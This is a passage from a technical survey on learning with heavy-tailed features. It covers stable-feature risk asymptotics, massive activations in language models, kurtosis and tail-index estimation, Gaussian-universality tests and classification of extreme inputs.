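
### Independent features with infinite variance

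In an elliptical model, all the features of a sample are large together, but interference in a sensor array may affect only a few coordinates at a time. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima worked out the limiting error for the second case in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-tailed Data* (October 2026).

The features are independent draws from a symmetric stable distribution, usually called α-stable. Its index α is the tail index β of the earlier sections. It lies between 0 and 2, so the variance is infinite. The Cauchy distribution has β = 1, and the normal distribution is the limiting case β = 2. If S₁, …, S_d are independent copies of S, the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ has the same distribution as (Σⱼ |wⱼ|^β)^(1/β) S.

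The response is Y = d^(−1/β)⟨w, X⟩ + W, where the factor d^(−1/β) keeps the signal at a constant size as d grows. The learner minimises a convex loss plus a penalty on the weights. The loss may be the squared loss or one with bounded slope, subject to a curvature condition. By the rule for weighted sums, the error of the prediction at a new point, leaving out the noise in the new response, has the distribution of

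q^(1/β) S, where q = (1/d) Σⱼ |ŵⱼ − wⱼ|^β.

In the limit q becomes a fixed number, and the whole distribution of prediction errors depends on the training procedure only through it.

Calculating q is harder for stable features than for normal ones. With normal features, each data point has a negligible influence on any one weight, and the combined influence is statistically the same for all weights, so a few numbers describe it. With stable features, a handful of very large values can provide most of the information about a weight. For β = 1.5, the expected number of samples in which a given feature exceeds d^(1/β) in size is about 0.4k, however large d is. At k = 1, about two thirds of the features have no such value, and at k = 10 about 2% have none. The same model can therefore learn some weights well and others badly.

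Takanami and colleagues describe each weight error as the minimiser of a random function with three parts: the penalty, a random slope caused by the noise, and a random convex curve that pulls the weight towards its true value. This curve would be the same parabola for every weight if the features were normally distributed, but here its shape varies, so the theory needs a probability distribution over functions.

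Takanami and colleagues derive a universality law for heavy tails from this description. If the features are independent and symmetric with P(|X| > t) ≈ C t^(−β) and β < 2, the limiting error depends on their distribution only through β and C. In simulations with 256 features, stable, Pareto and Student's t features with matching tails all gave the predicted error. Neither this law nor the Gaussian one covers the Pareto variable with index 3, which has finite variance but is not sub-Gaussian. The paper assigns all finite-variance features to the Gaussian class, although the theorem it cites covers only sub-Gaussian ones.

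### Typical errors and rare large ones

For large k, q is proportional to 1/k, so the median prediction error falls like k^(−1/β), compared with k^(−1/2) for normal features. With β = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in k makes the median error about 21 times smaller, compared with 10 times for normal features. But the chance that the error exceeds a fixed size t falls only like 1/k, while for normal features it falls exponentially in k.

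Both effects come from extreme values. In training, the largest of a feature's n values gives a precise estimate of its weight, so the typical error is small. At a new point, a different feature may take an extreme value and magnify the remaining error in its weight. Summed over all features, this chance is about Cq/t^β, which is proportional to 1/k.

A better learning method cannot remove the slow decline. If the true weights and the noise are normal with known variances, ridge regression with the right penalty is the Bayes-optimal method, and Takanami and colleagues show that for large k it has

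q ≈ 2^(−β/2) σ^β / ( Γ(1 + β/2) k ),

where Γ is the gamma function. The table gives the resulting errors for σ = 1.

| Features | Median error, k = 100 | Median error, k = 10,000 | Chance of an error above 1, k = 100 | Chance of an error above 1, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (β = 1) | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Stable, β = 1.5 | 0.034 | 0.0016 | 0.26% | 0.0026% |
| Normal | 0.067 | 0.0067 | below 10⁻²² | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |

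At k = 100, the typical error of the model with Cauchy features is about an eighth of that of the model with normal features, but one in 200 of its predictions is off by more than 1. A guarantee on the mean squared error would not capture this improvement, because that error is infinite for every β < 2.

In their simulations, Takanami and colleagues used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, with a ridge penalty, standard normal weights and noise of standard deviation 0.5. With 128 features and eight repetitions, the median error and the chance of a large error closely matched the theory. The distribution of individual weight errors also matched closely in a run with 4,096 features.

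The simulations matter because the derivation is not a proof. Takanami and colleagues use the replica method of statistical physics, as do both papers by Adomaityte and co-authors. The method treats the training loss as the energy of a physical system, averages over the data for several identical copies of the system, and extends the resulting formula from whole numbers of copies to zero copies. No general theorem justifies the last step. For normally distributed features, mathematicians have since proved many of the formulas that physicists first found this way.

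The calculation also shows that, for the same distribution of feature-vector lengths, the Bayes-optimal q is smaller at every k with independent features than with elliptical ones. The large values of independent features occur in different samples and coordinates, so they provide information about many weights. In an elliptical model, the large values are concentrated in a few samples, and each sample measures only one combination of the weights. The difference disappears as k grows, and both models approach the formula above, including its constant.

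## How large features are in trained networks (2020 to 2026)

In a trained network, the features of interest are often activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Most activations are bounded, but for a guarantee, how far the bound lies above the typical values matters more than whether a bound exists.

### Bounds that hold by construction

Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the activations of an image network with fixed weights and continuous layers are bounded. A language model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to a maximum length, so it has finitely many possible inputs and each activation has a largest value. The embedding table, which gives each token its initial feature vector, is also finite, so the largest embedding norm can be computed without assuming anything about tails.

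For deeper layers, nobody can check all inputs, but normalisation gives a simple limit. Many language models apply root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) before each block of computation. Without its learned rescaling, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as

RMSNorm(h) = √d h/‖h‖.

For d = 4,096, the output always has length 64. The mean square of its coordinates is exactly 1, so a typical coordinate is near 1 in size. But if h has only one non-zero coordinate, that coordinate becomes 64 in size.

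For weights of length B, the largest possible prediction is 64B, and a contraction bound for the squared loss again depends on this maximum. A typical prediction is only about B if the normalised features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1.

The learned rescaling multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, so the lengths can differ again. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, observed this in the language model Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, RMSNorm amplifies the first token of a text about as much as the others. In layer 7 it amplifies the first token far more, because that token's large coordinates coincide with large factors. A feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, then magnifies the first token further, to hundreds of times its size in the previous layer.

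### Massive activations

Researchers had noticed unusually large coordinates in GPT-2 by 2021. Sun, Chen and colleagues studied the most extreme values in the hidden state, the vectors passed from layer to layer before normalisation, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size.

| Model | Largest activation | Level that 1% exceed | Median |
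|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The LLaMA2-7B hidden state in this comparison has about 40,000 activations. If they were draws from a normal distribution, the largest would be about 1.6 times the 99th percentile, but it is about 2,400 times the 99th percentile. No single power law fits these values either, because the tail index would have to be 3.8 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, 0.6 from the 99th percentile to the 100th largest value, and 1.6 from the 100th to the 10th largest.

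In LLaMA2-70B, the largest activations exceed 15,000. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, report that activations in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the 16-bit float16 format can store. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B by the criterion they used. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, also found massive activations in image classifiers.

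Massive activations are also predictable. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean.

The tail of such a feature therefore depends on what counts as one draw. If each draw is a text and the feature is this coordinate at the first token, the feature is almost constant. If each draw is instead a random token from texts of 4,096 tokens, and only the first token has the massive value, the coordinate is about 2,600 with probability 1/4,096 and otherwise close to zero. Its norm-equivalence constant L is then about 8, and the fourth-moment theorem for least squares would require at least 800,000 points per feature. The coordinate makes a rare jump of known size, like the bounded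 features with large L in the first section.

Normalisation makes massive activations even more uniform. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio of the first two is nearly the same as that of the last two, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If we ignore the other coordinates, RMSNorm turns both pairs into about 55 and 33, although their original sizes differ by a factor of three. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirm directly that the vectors of different affected tokens point in almost the same direction.

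### How training changes the largest activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: RMSNorm before each block, 100 billion training tokens | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 10.4 |
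| 200 billion training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 10.0 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block, input RMSNorm only where attention weights are computed | 92 | 10.0 |

The largest activation varies by a factor of about 40 among the four designs with perplexities between 9.8 and 10.1. A guarantee proportional to that activation would vary by the same factor, even though the models predict about equally well.

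Removing large activations after training can be far more harmful. When Owen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA-2-7B to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977. Replacing them with their average values left it at 5.13. The exact values thus carry almost no information about the text, but the later layers depend on their presence. In Phi-4, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23.

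These results are a reason for caution about truncating single coordinates inside a trained network. Shrinking a whole vector, as Zhu does, does not change the next block's input if RMSNorm is applied first, because RMSNorm divides out the vector's length.

Fahradyan and colleagues argue that large activations also protect against small changes in the input by keeping hidden states away from points where the network's response changes abruptly. In a small GPT model, setting the four dominant activations to zero reduced accuracy from 63% to 26%, and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under a deliberate attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect.

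Many studies summarise the outliers by their kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, which equals 3 for a normal variable. For a single feature with mean zero, the kurtosis is L⁴ in that feature's direction. *ButterflyQuant* (2025) reports an average kurtosis of 8.2 for LLaMA-2-7B and 12.4 for the layers that compute attention weights. These correspond to L = 1.7 and 1.9, close to the 1.73 of a t-distributed feature with five degrees of freedom.

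Rotating the coordinates lowered the average kurtosis from 8.2 to 4.5. Norm equivalence covers all directions, so rotation cannot change L, and kurtosis along the coordinates can understate it. Pooling coordinates with different variances can overstate L, because it raises the kurtosis even if each coordinate is normal.

Kurtosis also depends on the optimiser and the architecture. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) grows beyond 100 with Adam but stays much lower with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reduced the kurtosis of some activations by up to several orders of magnitude, at the same training loss, by changing the architecture.

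### What a sample can show about a tail

The usual way to estimate a tail index is the Hill estimator. If a variable Z has tail t^(−β), then for values of Z above a high threshold u, log(Z/u) is exponentially distributed with mean 1/β. The estimator averages this logarithm over the k largest values, with the k-th largest as u, and takes the reciprocal. Its standard error is about β/√k. For β = 3 and k = 50, a 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8. Under the general bounds for heavy-tailed losses, the squared loss would have a limiting rate of n^(−0.09) for β = 2.2 and n^(−0.47) for β = 3.8.

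The Hill estimator gives a tail index even when the data have no power-law tail. For a normal sample, it gives about 9 when applied to the largest 1% of values and about 18 for the largest 0.01%. An estimate that keeps rising as the calculation is limited to more extreme values suggests a light tail, but detecting the rise takes a lot of data.

Published indices for language models mostly describe eigenvalues, not feature values. *AlphaQ* (2026) applies the estimator to the eigenvalues of weight matrices and reports the exponent of the density, which is β + 1. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared such power-law fits with alternatives. The comparison with a log-normal distribution, which has finite moments of every order, was inconclusive in all 145 layers of GPT2-Large and all 64 of Pythia-1B. Even the comparison with an exponential distribution was inconclusive in more than 90%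 of the layers.

Weight tails are also not a reliable guide to feature tails. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models trained with two optimisers, Adam and Muon. Their weights had almost the same kurtosis, but the kurtosis of their activations differed on six of eight benchmarks. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reported that the excess kurtosis of the weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 and then fell sharply within a single training run. Gradient tails also need to be measured separately. For a linear predictor with the squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the error times the feature vector, so its tail can be heavier than that of either factor.

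No sample can rule out larger values that occur more rarely. If 100 independent texts contain no activation above some level, up to 3% of all texts could still contain one, at 95% confidence. Adding more texts helps more than using longer ones, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

### Testing Gaussian formulas on real features

A formula for normally distributed features may predict the error well even when the features are not normal. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) applied such a formula for ridge regression to real data, including handwritten digits, and the formula matched the measured learning curves. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) refit the last layer of a three-layer network trained on digits by ridge regression, and found that the predicted error agreed well overall with the measured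 error. According to the paper, the theory covers only some networks.

The largest of these tests is by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*. Their features are derivatives of an image network's output with respect to its weights, mostly from pretrained networks with 18 to 101 layers. They predicted the error of ridge regression with generalised cross-validation, which uses only the training data:

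predicted risk = training error / (1 − average leverage)².

Across five combinations of network and data set, the correlation between predicted and actual risk ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. More than 90% of the predictions had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09. The predictions were less accurate when the ridge penalty was small. A measure based on the length of the fitted weights, as in classical bounds, was negatively correlated with the risk in all five cases.

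Wei and colleagues prove the formula under a random-matrix condition that holds for linear functions of independent variables. The formula can fail when leverages are unequal, as in the earlier example, where half of the samples have all features equal to zero. With four times as many samples as features, the average leverage is 0.25 and the training error of least squares is 0.75σ², so the formula predicts a risk of 1.33σ². That is correct for standard normal features, but the actual risk in this example is 1.5σ². The formula's accuracy on image networks suggests that their leverages were not unequal enough to matter at the penalties tested.

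*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) separates errors in the risk formula from the effects of non-normal features. It uses principal components of images as features and generates the responses from a linear model. For handwritten digits, the risk with normal features of the same covariance stayed within 3.4% of the prediction. The risk with the image features deviated more, especially under weak regularisation, but the formula still matched the main shape of the risk curve, including its peak where the number of features equals the sample size.

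Proofs of such formulas often assume that quadratic functions of X concentrate around their means. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) requires exponential tails for every function XᵀAX with a positive semidefinite matrix A. The squared length of X meets this condition automatically after RMSNorm without rescaling. For a single direction, the condition requires the projection of X to be sub-Gaussian, which a coordinate with rare massive values satisfies only with poor constants.

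All these tests use ridge regression, so they are weak evidence that the features resemble normal ones. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* proves that, in its model, a classifier trained with the squared loss has the same limiting error rate as one trained on normal features with matching means and covariances. For other losses, the paper guarantees this only if the independent components that carry information about the class are normal within each class.

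### Learning from the most extreme inputs

A low overall error can hide poor predictions for extreme inputs. If 1% of feature vectors are longer than t, a classifier that gets all of them wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, survey methods that instead minimise the error among long vectors,

P( g(X) ≠ Y | ‖X‖ > t ),

by training on the k longest of n vectors.

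The main assumption is regular variation, which means that as t grows, the distribution of X/t among vectors longer than t approaches a fixed limit. Length and direction are then almost independent, and the length has a power tail. If both classes have the same tail index, the best classifier for extreme inputs depends in the limit only on the direction X/‖X‖. Directions have length 1, so the learner works with bounded features no matter how heavy the original tail is. RMSNorm also keeps only the direction, scaled by √d. If the coordinates have different tail indices, the method first replaces each value with a function of its rank.

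The excess risk is of order √(V log(1/δ)/k) for large k, where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many subsets of points the classifiers can pick out. There is also a bias because even the longest vectors in the sample have finite length. The effective sample size is k, and including more points increases the bias. For V = 10 and δ = 1%, the best explicit inequality in the survey bounds the error in conditional frequencies by 1.6 when k = 100, which is uninformative, and by 0.19 when k = 10,000. The regression version, from *On Regression in Extreme Regions* (2023), also needs a bounded response.

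The LHTR method applies this idea to text. It trains a network to map the feature vectors of BERT, an early language model, to vectors with a chosen heavy-tailed distribution. One classifier handles the long vectors and another handles the rest. Since the label of a long vector should depend only on its direction, lengthening the vector and converting it back to text produces new training examples with the same label. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, LHTR outperformed the baseline models, particularly for long vectors. Because the method creates the heavy tail, its success does not imply that BERT's own features are heavy-tailed.
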